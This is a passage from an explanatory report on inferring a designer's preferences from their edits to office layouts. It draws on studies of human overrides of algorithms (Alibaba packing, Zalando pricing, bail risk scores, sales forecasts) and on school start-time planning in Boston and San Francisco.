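The differences between CMA-ES-IG and the other methods were all significant, except that it did not differ significantly from the information-only method in ease of use. The participants were university students, and the study measured their impressions, not whether the robots had learned the right preferences. In idealised simulations, the information-only method learned preferences more accurately than CMA-ES-IG with four features, and CMA-ES-IG was more accurate only with 16 or more. The robot tasks used four and six features, so people may have preferred a method that learned their preferences slightly less accurately. CMA-ES-IG could still be worthwhile if people give feedback for longer when using it.

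After a pilot study, Dennler and colleagues added a box where participants could keep their favourite movement for comparison. Takagi had similarly reported that letting people replay the best sound so far was significantly more effective than making them remember it.

### Replacing the person with an AI judge

Some recent systems avoid human fatigue by having an AI model choose the survivors. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) uses language models to judge qualities that people can describe but not calculate. In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (2026), a model that interprets images judges how well simulated creatures match a text description. The researchers also ran a small experiment with people choosing instead, to compare the results.

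An AI judge doesn't tire, but it can make the same mistake in every generation. *Evolution & Foundation* (2026) describes tests in which Google's Gemini chose which abstract images would produce the next generation. When the researchers showed it the same images 20 times in different orders, it tended to choose the ones shown first. With 12 images, it seemed to overlook some of the later ones completely. Even the most effective way of presenting the images didn't remove the bias when there were more than two.

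An AI judge also has no information about a particular designer's taste unless the program supplies some, such as past edits. Without it, the judge could score office layouts for calmness only by a general idea of what looks calm.

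## Telling preference from error, effort and private knowledge

A designer may turn a desk away from the door because the mouse slipped, or because builders are about to brick up that door. Neither edit shows a change of taste, but most of the methods described so far would adjust the weight on facing the door after either one. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes the general difficulty of learning something in a person's mind, such as a preference, from data that show only what the person did. It compares behaviour to sonar echoes, which a submarine crew can turn into distances only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Similarly, a program needs a response model to infer preferences from edits, and collecting more edits doesn't supply one.

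### Four other causes of an edit

A slip is a change the person didn't mean to make. It usually stands alone and often affects something next to the intended target, and a person who notices it undoes it within seconds. The program should therefore wait briefly before learning from an edit and ignore anything the person undoes. Unnoticed slips are harder to detect because they look like any other edit until they fail to recur. StROL, a robotics method mentioned in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, deals with them in the learning rule, using stability analysis to make the updates more robust to noisy or suboptimal corrections.

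Someone who is exploring makes changes to see what they look like, so the log contains several different versions in a short time, with some reversals, before the person settles on one. A change can make the solution temporarily worse. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* allows for this by assuming that people trade off corrections that help the robot immediately against corrections that help it over the whole task. A program should learn mainly from the version the designer finally accepts, as the intermediate rooms in the dungeon tool showed.

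People also edit in ways that save work. A designer who wants one desk turned may rotate the whole row because the software does that with one click, or may stop at three desks because the other two are awkward to reach. The program should treat such an edit as better than the original layout but not necessarily as the layout the designer wanted, as Wang and Fitzgerald do with corrections to a robot. Edits that save effort depend on the tools and the workload, so the same shortcut appears in rooms that have little in common, and more often when the job is difficult or the day is nearly over. The best response is to make the intended change easier, for instance by letting the designer turn single desks with one click, and then see whether the pattern persists.

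Finally, the person may know something that isn't in the system's data, such as the builders' plans for the door. These edits cluster around one place, date or customer, and the editor can usually name the fact behind them. The system should store that fact as data or a constraint and apply it only where it holds, without changing the weights.

These patterns overlap. If the program has no information about windows, a designer who turns desks to avoid glare may seem to have made a mistake. The tests for a missing criterion can flag an edit that fits none of the listed preferences, but they can't show which of these causes produced it.

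### One contrary edit

After the designer's first edit, the noisy-choice model gave probabilities of 0.15, 0.38 and 0.48 to weights of 0, 0.6 and 1 on desks facing the door. Suppose that in the next office the designer turns three desks away from the door and no other score changes. The edit lowers the layout's value by 3*w*, so with *β* = 1 its probability is

1 / (1 + exp(3*w*)).

This is 0.50 if *w* is 0, 0.14 if *w* is 0.6 and 0.05 if *w* is 1. Multiplying by the earlier probabilities and rescaling gives 0.49, 0.36 and 0.15. One contrary edit has therefore reversed the ranking of the weights, changing the most probable from 1 to 0.

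The second edit is stronger evidence than the first because it would be very unlikely if the weight were high. The first edit was about 3.3 times as probable with a weight of 1 as with a weight of 0, whereas the second is more than ten times as probable with a weight of 0 as with a weight of 1. Turning the desks towards the door lost a point of compactness, so even a designer who cared about the door had some reason not to do it, but turning them away gained nothing on any listed criterion.

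The program's next proposal depends on how it uses these probabilities. If it uses the most probable weight, it goes back to layout A, but if it uses the average weight, which has fallen from 0.70 to 0.37, layout B still scores 0.1 points higher than A. The average is safer here because it doesn't jump when a different weight becomes the most probable.

The table compares several ways of handling the contrary edit.

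| Treatment | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.6 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the contrary edit | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Count it fully | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Assume that one edit in five is accidental | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Use *β* = 0.2 for the contrary edit only | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Count it fully, then see two more edits like the first | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

The third row applies the same allowance to both edits. If an accidental edit is equally likely to go either way, the probability of each edit becomes 0.8 times the usual figure plus 0.2 × 0.5. The ranking still reverses, but the three weights are much closer together.

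In the fourth row, the update is smaller and the high weight remains the most probable. But the program needs a specific reason to discount this edit, such as an undo a moment later or a record that the designer was working in a hurry. If it discounts an edit simply because it disagrees with earlier ones, it will keep its first guess whatever the later evidence. If it instead discounts every edit equally, it can learn almost nothing. With *β* = 0.2 for both edits, the probabilities are 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32.

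The coactive update has the same difficulty. With a step of 0.2, the first edit raises the weight on door-facing to 0.6 and the second lowers it back to zero. The two edits cancel with any fixed step. If the program halves the step for the second edit, a weight of 0.3 remains, which is still enough to rank B above A when compactness has a weight of 0.8. A shrinking step helps protect earlier learning from one late slip, but it also makes the program slower to adapt when a designer's taste has really changed.

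Repeated edits are stronger evidence of a preference if their errors are independent. In the last row, two more edits like the first make 0.6 the most probable weight, with only an 11% chance that the designer doesn't care about the door. Slips rarely repeat in the same direction, but shortcuts and edits based on private knowledge often do.

Asking the designer is often quicker. The program could show both offices and ask whether the latest change should apply elsewhere too or only in this room. If the designer says that this door opens onto a noisy stairwell, the program can record the stairwell and drop the edit from its evidence about *w*, which restores the probabilities in the first row.

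A question like this also gives the person a chance to reconsider. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) notes that treating every choice as a preference preserves people's mistakes, and that steering everyone towards the same choice ignores how people differ. It proposes using algorithms as thought partners to bring people closer to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, where a person's judgements about particular cases agree with their general principles.

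However, the wording of the question matters. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions that judges made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which Albright thinks may be because recommendations change the downsides of certain decisions for judges. A designer might similarly click "yes" because agreeing is easier than explaining. The program should present the two options neutrally, without marking either as recommended.

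### Larger boxes in Alibaba's warehouses

A field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba shows how much a company can gain by predicting edits without determining their causes. Warehouse workers received instructions from a packing algorithm on which items to put in which box and in what order. The algorithm was designed to minimise empty space. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box. A departure from an algorithm's recommendation in day-to-day work is called an override.

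Sun and colleagues attribute the overrides to two causes. In what they call information deviations, workers had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. In complexity deviations, workers could not or would not follow the instructions exactly. For example, an order with many items or odd shapes may fit the prescribed box in the algorithm's calculations but be very hard to pack by hand. On average, the overrides increased packing time, so the information deviations did not save enough time to offset the complexity deviations.

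The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and the new algorithm changed the instructions for those packages in advance. According to an article on Washington University's *Olin Blog*, it prescribed a larger box for orders likely to confuse workers, to reduce delays even if materials cost more.

The researchers then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. According to the Kellogg School of Management's summary, the experiment ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018 and involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Among the packages the model had targeted, workers switched to a larger box 29.5% of the time under the old algorithm and 23.8% under the new one (30.1% and 24.5% in the Kellogg summary). Average packing time for those packages fell by 4.5%. The potential saving is more than $2.6 million a year, according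 to the *Olin Blog* article.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that anticipating overrides saved time, but the result doesn't show that workers prefer large boxes. A program that had learned a general preference for spare room would have prescribed larger boxes for every package, including the 94.2% that workers packed as instructed. Even among the targeted packages, workers using the old algorithm used the prescribed size about 70% of the time, so the new algorithm must have given many orders a larger box than they needed.

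The new algorithm also treats both causes alike, although they call for different long-term remedies. If a worker knows that a soft toy won't compress as far as the database indicates, someone should correct the database. If the packing sequence is too hard to follow, a clearer diagram might let the worker use the smaller box. Choosing the larger box avoids the override in both cases, but it removes the evidence that could have shown which problem the warehouse had.

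### Predicting an edit and learning a preference

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner likes crisps but buys only small bags, to avoid eating too many. Because the crisps run out quickly, the pantry orders larger bags and then more of them. Its predictions improve as the owner eats more, but the owner becomes less happy with it.

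A study of Facebook that they describe found a similar gap in practice. Facebook's feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower, even after the researchers controlled for users' interest in the content. Yet users showed no such difference when asked how much they wanted to see particular posts. People scroll through a feed quickly and often without much thought. The pattern didn't appear in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, where people choose more deliberately, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version of the task. This is a reason to record how quickly someone made each change in an edit log and to test whether slower edits show the same preferences as faster ones.

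Expert decisions also vary with circumstances. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists may make as much as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. A program that learns to predict their diagnoses will also copy those they make when tired. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no algorithm for automating medical judgements that allows for fatigue. Most don't record how long the radiologist had been working. An edit log could easily include the time since the editor's last break, which would let the program check whether a supposed preference appears only late in the day.

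Behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes without some assumption about how people make mistakes. In the noisy-choice model, for example, *β* multiplies the value of each option, so reversing the sign of *β* and of every weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A designer who wants compact, bright offices and usually chooses well would therefore make the same edits as one who wants cramped, dark offices with poor use of space and usually chooses badly. The edits can't rule out the second account, even though nobody would believe it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, so the program has to assume something about people, such as that *β* is positive.

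Evidence from different situations can narrow down the possible explanations. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* proposes that we have inferred a hidden quantity well only if it predicts well in a wide variety of situations, including ones where somebody intervenes to change the suspected cause. In the warehouse, we might give workers better diagrams. If they stop taking larger boxes, they were avoiding difficult instructions, and if they continue, they may know something about the goods.

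### Blocking price changes at Zalando

A company that has predicted an override can also block it and measure the result. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this at Zalando, a European fashion retailer. Each week an algorithm forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discounts, and picks the discounts that should bring the highest profit while meeting a revenue target. Managers who specialise in one category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then propose a lower price. During the period studied, their changes affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

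These managers have knowledge the algorithm lacks, because fashion trends move quickly and are hard to turn into data. But they always propose the same discount in every country, while the algorithm sets a separate one for each. Huelden and colleagues attribute this to workload, since an average category contains about 39,000 products and choosing one discount per product keeps the work manageable. A program that learned from the managers' edits might instead infer that they prefer uniform discounts. Interviews also showed that some managers distrusted the algorithm.

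The researchers ranked the proposed changes by the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. Their first experiment used only the worse half, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days they blocked the changes for a randomly chosen part of this group, without telling the managers who had proposed them. Blocking raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and raised profit by 237%. The profit increase is so large partly because some of these products would otherwise have lost money. Among the less harmful changes in this group, the gain in profit from blocking was 58% smaller.

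The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and the researchers blocked every proposed change for the treated products. Among products with an approved change, prices rose by 14% and revenue fell by 38%, but profit didn't change significantly overall. Profit fell when they blocked changes in the better half of the ranking and rose when they blocked those in the worse half, although the rise wasn't statistically significant.

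So some managers' changes added useful knowledge, and a simple prediction could help identify those changes. The prediction estimates whether an override will make money, but doesn't explain why the manager made it. A manager who cut the price of last season's coats to clear the warehouse might look mistaken after two weeks of lower profit, even if the space was worth more than the lost margin. Before blocking an override, a company should check that its measure of success includes what the manager was trying to achieve.

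*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at another large retailer improved forecasts by selectively overriding a model when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but could make them worse when they faced pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

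A judge might override the algorithm because they prefer to release more or fewer people, or because they disagree with it about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues separated these two reasons by holding the release rate fixed. Suppose a judge releases 75 of 100 defendants and the algorithm recommends releasing 85. The fair comparison is with the 75 defendants whom the algorithm rates as least risky. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in being stricter would release those same 75, so the misconduct rate would be the same. If 12 of the judge's 75 commit misconduct and only 10 of the algorithm's 75 would have done so, the judge is worse than the algorithm at predicting risk.

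The calculation needs one more step because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The researchers could therefore estimate how the whole group would have behaved from the results of judges who released nearly everyone below a given risk score.

They estimate that 90% of the judges (standard error about 6 points) did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion and, less certainly, that 69% (standard error about 14 points) did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rates.

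The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges and had similar experience, so neither measure would have identified them. Past results were more useful, since the correlation between judges' performance in the first and second halves of their cases was 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. A program that learns from several editors could likewise give more weight to those whose earlier edits turned out well.

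The better judges seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. This change had no detectable effect on misconduct. In an edit log, a similar reaction would appear as a burst of matching edits after a striking event, which a program could easily mistake for a new preference. Scrutiny can change decisions too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges followed detention recommendations much more often just before an election.

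Angelova and colleagues also built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the information available to the algorithm. The model's predictions were better than the weaker judges' actual decisions because they left out the noise, but worse than the better judges' decisions because the model couldn't include their private knowledge. Imitation can therefore improve on some people's decisions but lose the useful knowledge in others'. Huelden and colleagues mention a field experiment by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer in which an automated version of salespeople, built from their past pricing, made recommendations that increased profits.

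The bail study could score overrides because the law gives these judges a single aim, to release most defendants while limiting misconduct. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so the weaker judges' records don't seem to reflect different priorities among offences. Edits to an office layout can rarely be tested so clearly. If a designer turns desks to avoid glare, someone can measure the light on the screens before and after. But if the designer simply likes how the room looks with the desks facing the door, no later outcome can show that the edit was a mistake, and the program has to rely on repeated choices and on what the designer says.

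## Edits that serve an interest, and whose preferences count

Suppose the client's head of sales keeps moving the sales desks next to the windows to get the best seats for the sales team. These edits are political, unlike slips, shortcuts or edits that reflect private knowledge about the building. A political edit serves the editor's own interest or position instead of the system's purpose, which here is to find a layout that suits the whole office. The preference behind it may be genuine, but the program will apply it to people who don't share it.

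### Why a political edit can look reliable

Honest edits vary with the room. For example, the designer who usually turned desks towards the door turned three desks away from a door that opened onto a noisy stairwell. Edits that serve an interest in having the best seats follow the same pattern in every room, because that interest doesn't change.

Under the noisy-choice model, this regularity is strong evidence. Suppose each edit by the head of sales moves one sales desk to a window and lowers compactness by a point. If *v* is the weight on sales desks by windows, each edit changes the layout's value by *v* − 1. With *β* = 1, the probability of each edit is 0.73 if *v* is 2 and 0.27 if *v* is 0, a ratio of about 2.7. For four edits, the ratio is about 55. A program that started with the two weights equally likely would then give less than a 2% chance that *v* is 0. The designer's four edits,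 three towards the door and one away, still left an 11% chance that the designer didn't care about the door.

Giving more weight to consistent editors would therefore help the head of sales. The test for a missing criterion wouldn't catch the problem either, because a weight on placing sales desks by windows explains all four edits.

Restating the preference without naming who benefits is more useful. If the head of sales says staff need daylight to check fabric samples, the same reason applies to the purchasing team, who also handle fabrics. The program can then show a layout with purchasing by the windows for the head of sales to judge against the original. Someone who accepts the reason only when it favours their own team may be protecting an interest, or may know that their team needs the light more.

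### Three ways to combine six edits

Suppose the head of sales makes four edits, each implying a weight of 2 on placing sales desks by windows. Two colleagues make one edit each, both implying a weight of 0. The program must use a single weight for the next layout.

| Rule | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average over edits | (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 6 | 1.33 |
| Average over people | (2 + 0 + 0) / 3 | 0.67 |
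| Median person | Middle value of 0, 0 and 2 | 0 |

If moving a sales desk to a window still lowers compactness by one point, the program makes the move only when the weight is above 1. So only the first rule gives the sales team the windows.

Averaging over edits gives the most weight to whoever edits most. That may be the person who knows the office best, but it may also be the person with the most spare time or the authority to reopen a finished plan. Averaging over people removes this advantage, but one person's single careless edit then counts as much as another's four deliberate ones. The median favours agreement, since one person with an unusual preference can't move it when the other two agree.

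The last two rules also depend on who counts as a separate person. If the head of sales asks two members of the sales team to make the same edit, the average over people rises from 0.67 to 1.2 and the median from 0 to 2. Counting each department once would prevent this, but would give a department of two the same influence as one of fifty. None of the rules counts people who made no edits, even though they sit in the office too.

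The median can also leave out a legitimate minority need. Suppose that, instead of the head of sales, a wheelchair user edits four layouts to widen the aisles, and the colleagues' edits imply no weight on aisle width. The numbers are the same as before, so the median is again 0 and the next layout may have aisles too narrow for a wheelchair. No formula using only these numbers can distinguish the two cases. Somebody has to decide that access is a requirement and take it out of the average, for instance by setting a minimum aisle width.

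*A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) describes a similar combination in a large, ideologically mixed school district. Community members and policymakers influenced the model's inputs, but the researchers also tried to ensure that its proposals did not unduly burden any demographic group. They acknowledge that they did only limited work on how survey-derived weights might affect the results.

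### What people gain by exaggerating

Once people know how the program combines their edits, they may edit strategically. Suppose the head of sales wants the final weight to be 2. If the program averages over people, honest edits produce only 0.67, but edits that imply a weight of 6 produce (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2. The two colleagues can respond by moving sales desks away from the windows until their edits imply −3 each, which brings the average back to 0 but leaves nobody's edits showing what they actually want.

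The median removes the incentive to exaggerate, provided everyone wants the final weight to be as close as possible to their own ideal. The head of sales is already above the median, so giving a higher number doesn't change it. Giving a lower number either leaves the median unchanged or moves it further from their ideal.

The median resists exaggeration, but it can do more harm than the average when everyone is honest. Suppose the harm to each person is the square of the distance between the final weight and their ideal. The total harm is then 4 at the median of 0, which is 50% more than the 2.67 at the honest average of 0.67. Taking the median of each criterion separately can be worse still. If three people each care about a different criterion and give the other two a weight of 0, all three medians are 0 and the program gives no weight to anything that anyone wanted.

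Such guarantees also depend on people behaving as the theory assumes. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021) used parents' accounts, policy documents and elementary school applications to examine why San Francisco's school assignment system hadn't supported the district's goals. It concluded that the algorithm's theoretical promises relied on assumptions about how people would behave and use the system that clashed with real conditions. An office worker who doesn't know that the program takes a median may exaggerate anyway. The exaggeration won't move the weight, but it will make the edits misleading for anyone who later reads them to find a missing criterion.

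### Forecasts under pressure

Sales forecasting provides better evidence about edits that serve an interest than layout work does, because later sales show whether a change helped. Software predicts how much of each product customers will buy, and managers can adjust the prediction. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies and found that managers had adjusted 75% of them.

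At the three companies that weren't retailers, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 points. More than a third of the upward adjustments raised a forecast that was already too high. If managers had made only downward adjustments, the reduction would have been over 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin think the most likely explanation for the mistaken increases is optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing.

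Self-interest can produce the same pattern. Fildes and Goodwin (2021), in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, cite earlier work on operations departments that inflate forecasts to avoid running out of stock, and on forecasts set low so that sales staff earn rewards for exceeding them. FM magazine's *How algorithms and human conversations can remove forecasts’ bias perception* adds that managers may hide good news early in the year to avoid giving up resources or to keep a buffer in case of later problems.

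The 2021 paper examines a pharmaceutical company where managers spent about 80 person-hours a month in forecast meetings. They changed 62% of the baseline forecasts there, officially to include market knowledge. Only 51% of the changes improved accuracy (46% of upward changes and 59% of downward ones). The meetings gave product managers a chance to show their expertise and to push forecasts in directions that suited them.

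The software could extend past sales only in a straight line, but managers believed that sales of a medicine rise, level off and fall. Fildes and Goodwin argue that this limitation helped make the software acceptable because it gave managers a pretext for changes they wanted to make for other reasons. If so, a manager may enter a true explanation beside an edit but have a different motive for making it. But the argument rests on interviews and observed meetings, and the study doesn't estimate what share of the adjustments were political.

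A comparison between stores gives clearer evidence of outside pressure. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes an automotive parts retailer whose software recommends which parts each store should stock. The company owns some of the stores, and the rest have independent owners, who tend to be more careful with cash and to see the software as a sales ploy. Managers were no more likely to override the software for independent stores than for company stores. But their overrides for independent stores lowered the recommendation 37% of the time, compared with 7% for company stores, and often left out parts that would probably have sold.

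Counting the overrides would therefore have missed the pressure, which showed in their direction. An edit log can support the same check if it records who benefits from each change. But whether these overrides were political depends on whose purpose the software serves. They made the forecasts worse by the company's standard, but an independent owner who has to pay for unsold parts may reasonably want to stock fewer. The article suggests aligning the two sides' incentives, for example by selling on consignment, so that the owner doesn't pay for a part until it sells.

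*Coordinating judgmental forecasting* (2018) reports a laboratory experiment that separated deliberate bias from ordinary mistakes. People took the roles of different departments in a simulated company. Even without incentives, these roles led to deliberate biases equal to 8% of the forecast, and incentives tied to the role raised this to 14%. Giving more weight to people with accurate records halved the biases. Another scheme, which explicitly corrected biased contributions, reduced deliberate and accidental biases by 35%.

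Neither remedy transfers easily to an office layout, because later sales figures can't be used to measure how much the sales team deserved the space by the windows. Discussion may be more practical. *Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts* (Oliva and Watson, 2006) describes how the company Leitax used consensus forecasting to manage its departments' conflicting incentives and blind spots.

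### One-sided edits with a good reason

Adjustments that make forecasts less accurate don't necessarily show incompetence or bad motives. At the retailer in the 2007 study of four companies, managers' upward adjustments raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin found that the managers were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, not the most likely level of sales. Their hidden criterion was to avoid running out, and they had never told anyone that their "forecasts" meant something different.

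Edits can also lean in one direction because they correct an opposite bias in the software. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* summarises a 2026 study which found that managers lower forecasts that run too high and raise those that run too low. If the office program persistently undervalued daylight, everyone would move desks towards the windows, and the head of sales's edits would look less suspicious by comparison.

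Adjustments have a mixed record. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. It also found little evidence that managers made effective use of relevant information the software lacked. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment at a spare-parts chain in which letting staff adjust the forecasts raised profit by 4.92% on average. A company that blocked every one-sided edit as political could lose gains like these, so it needs to compare edits with the editor's interests and, where possible, with later results.

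### Boston's rejected timetable

Interests are harder to separate from the system's purpose when the system serves a whole city. In 2017, Boston's public schools worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to choose new start times for 125 schools. Start times affect family life. They also affect the cost of transport, because one bus can serve several schools if they start at different times.

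The district had asked residents about their broader values, which produced four main aims: high-school students should start after 8 a.m., younger children should finish before 4 p.m., schools with many special-education students should get priority, and savings on transport should go into classrooms. It also wanted to pursue these aims equitably. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, combined the objectives in a weighted average and explored tens of thousands of trade-offs. The chosen plan cut the share of high-school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary-school children finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%.

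In December 2017, the school committee unanimously approved a policy of setting start times by these aims. The proposed timetable would have changed start times at 84% of schools, moving some elementary schools from 9:30 to 7:15. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). The district shelved the plan later that month, and GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017) quotes the superintendent as admitting that the plan had disrupted family schedules more "than we intended". The start times never took effect, but the district adopted the researchers' more efficient bus routes.

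Some of the opposition served the interests of richer neighbourhoods, where elementary schools already tended to start later. The researchers noticed that most critics at one protest came from wealthier areas. Under the new plan, about 54% of students in every major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the old times, white students had the highest share of any group in that slot, at only 39%. But the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil-rights organisation, also opposed the plan, because poorer households have less flexibility to adjust to new times.

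Disruption was therefore a real criterion as well as a convenient argument for people who already had good start times. None of the four main aims measured how far a school's start time would move. A program could add that distance to the objective, and Bertsimas and colleagues accept that the protesting families had legitimate concerns that the model could include. Choosing the weight is difficult, because keeping start times more stable would have preserved more of the old inequality.

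The district surveyed families and staff about start times, but averaging the responses would have favoured better-off families, because response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students. Preferences also conflicted within schools. At one school that started at 7:30, only 17% of parents chose that time as their favourite, but the others didn't agree on an alternative.

*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), which uses school scheduling in simulated conversations to test AI agents, attributes Boston's failure to people feeling excluded. But the district had held 17 community meetings and, with other outreach, reached about 10,000 people. The Regulatory Review argues that, in this consultation, the district never made clear how the new times would affect students' schedules and gave families no chance to try out the model. It also acknowledges that too many families might have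 found the changes unacceptable however well the district explained them.

### Officials steer the search in San Francisco

Delarue and Martin later worked with Zhen Lian on start times for San Francisco's public schools, where they put more effort into letting people explore the options. According to UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, they replaced the detailed transport calculation with a simpler approximation, so the program could produce a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good ones and built a spreadsheet in which policymakers ticked boxes to set constraints and see the best remaining options.

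The speed mattered because officials could discover a problem, change a constraint and look again without waiting for the researchers. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* supports this design with a simple mathematical model of two teams with different expertise. In the model, when each team has to wait for the other, reducing that dependence helps more than making either team faster.

In 2021, the district changed the times at all 133 schools, and now saves more than $5 million a year on transport. Most schools now start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The timetable also gave many nearby elementary schools the same finishing time so that their teachers could train together, an aim that a calculation of bus costs alone would not have included.

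These officials chose the constraints, let the optimiser search within them, then examined the results and decided what to change. No program learned a hidden objective from their choices. In this report's terms, the officials were adjusters and enrichers who used software to work out what they wanted. The San Francisco case is therefore evidence for letting people steer a search, but not for inferring their preferences from edits.

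The comparison with Boston also can't show how much the interactive tool contributed, because other differences might have reduced the opposition in San Francisco. A new California law required later start times for older students, which gave the district a reason to act. Schools were teaching online when the district planned the change, so families were about to settle into a new routine anyway.

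The researchers describe a follow-up survey of approximately 27,000 parents and staff in 2022, and INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority approved of the changes. But Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), a student poster on the survey, counts only 6,304 responses, 531 of which left the satisfaction question blank, so 27,000 may be the number of people invited. According to the district's own page, SFUSD's *School Start Times* (2022), the invitations went to families and staff at elementary and K-8 schools. The results therefore provide little information about high-school students, whose sleep was a main reason for the law.

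Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. It was 4.09 among parents whose school had their first-choice time, 2.73 among those with their second choice and 1.84 among those with their third. Averages also differed by race, from 2.90 for American Indian or Alaskan Native respondents to 3.68 for Pacific Islanders. Adjusting for the make-up of the district changed the overall average by no more than 0.04. The survey suggests that many families found the timetable tolerable, but it can't show whether those who disliked it had a fair say. Most accounts describe district leaders as the main users of the tool, although *Let's Have a Conversation* also lists parents and principals.

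### Negotiation as a source of criteria

Political pressure can be evidence of people's preferences, so a learner should not remove all of it as noise. Bertsimas and colleagues take a version of the opposite view when they say that algorithms let leaders rely on an objective standard agreed by the community, instead of the political whims of special interests. But in Boston that standard itself came from a public consultation, and a learner that removed everything political would have missed the protests' evidence that the standard left out disruption.

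Even when people report their preferences honestly, satisfying those preferences may not achieve an institution's aims. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) discusses the school-assignment algorithm that San Francisco introduced in 2011, partly to make classrooms more diverse. The district found that the algorithm had not made them more diverse, largely because families' choices were segregated by race and income. Estimating each family's preferences more accurately would not have solved this, because satisfying them was not the district's only aim.

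A group may also have no settled preference to discover. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo describe working with San Francisco's school district on zones that would each contain several schools. No map satisfied all the district's ideal constraints, such as exact racial balance between zones. Staff couldn't say exactly how much imbalance to accept until they saw what each limit ruled out, and people could disagree about which limit to relax. The researchers therefore alternated between generating maps and revising the constraints with the people involved.

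The maps they compared required a trade-off between reducing poverty concentration in schools and keeping children close to their school. Only the plans with six or seven zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of historically underserved students who attended them, while a plan with 18 zones placed substantially more children within half a mile of their school. A learner could record which plan the district picked, but before the negotiation there was no agreed weight on distance for it to infer.

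Negotiation deserves more trust when the people it affects can take part, state their interests openly and see what each concession would require them to give up, and less when one party can edit the plan alone after the others have left. In the office, the head of sales could ask for two window desks for client meetings, and colleagues could agree in return for a quiet room. The program should store that bargain as a constraint on those two desks, with the names of the people who agreed to it and a review date. It shouldn't turn the bargain into a general weight for placing sales desks by windows, because nobody agreed to give the sales team window desks in every future office.

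## Testing whether the learned preference is right

The program inferred a weight of 0.6 on desks facing the door. Because nobody agreed to that weight, colleagues can't confirm it the way they could confirm a bargain over window desks. The firm therefore needs to check it against evidence the program hasn't already used.

### Predicting edits held back from training

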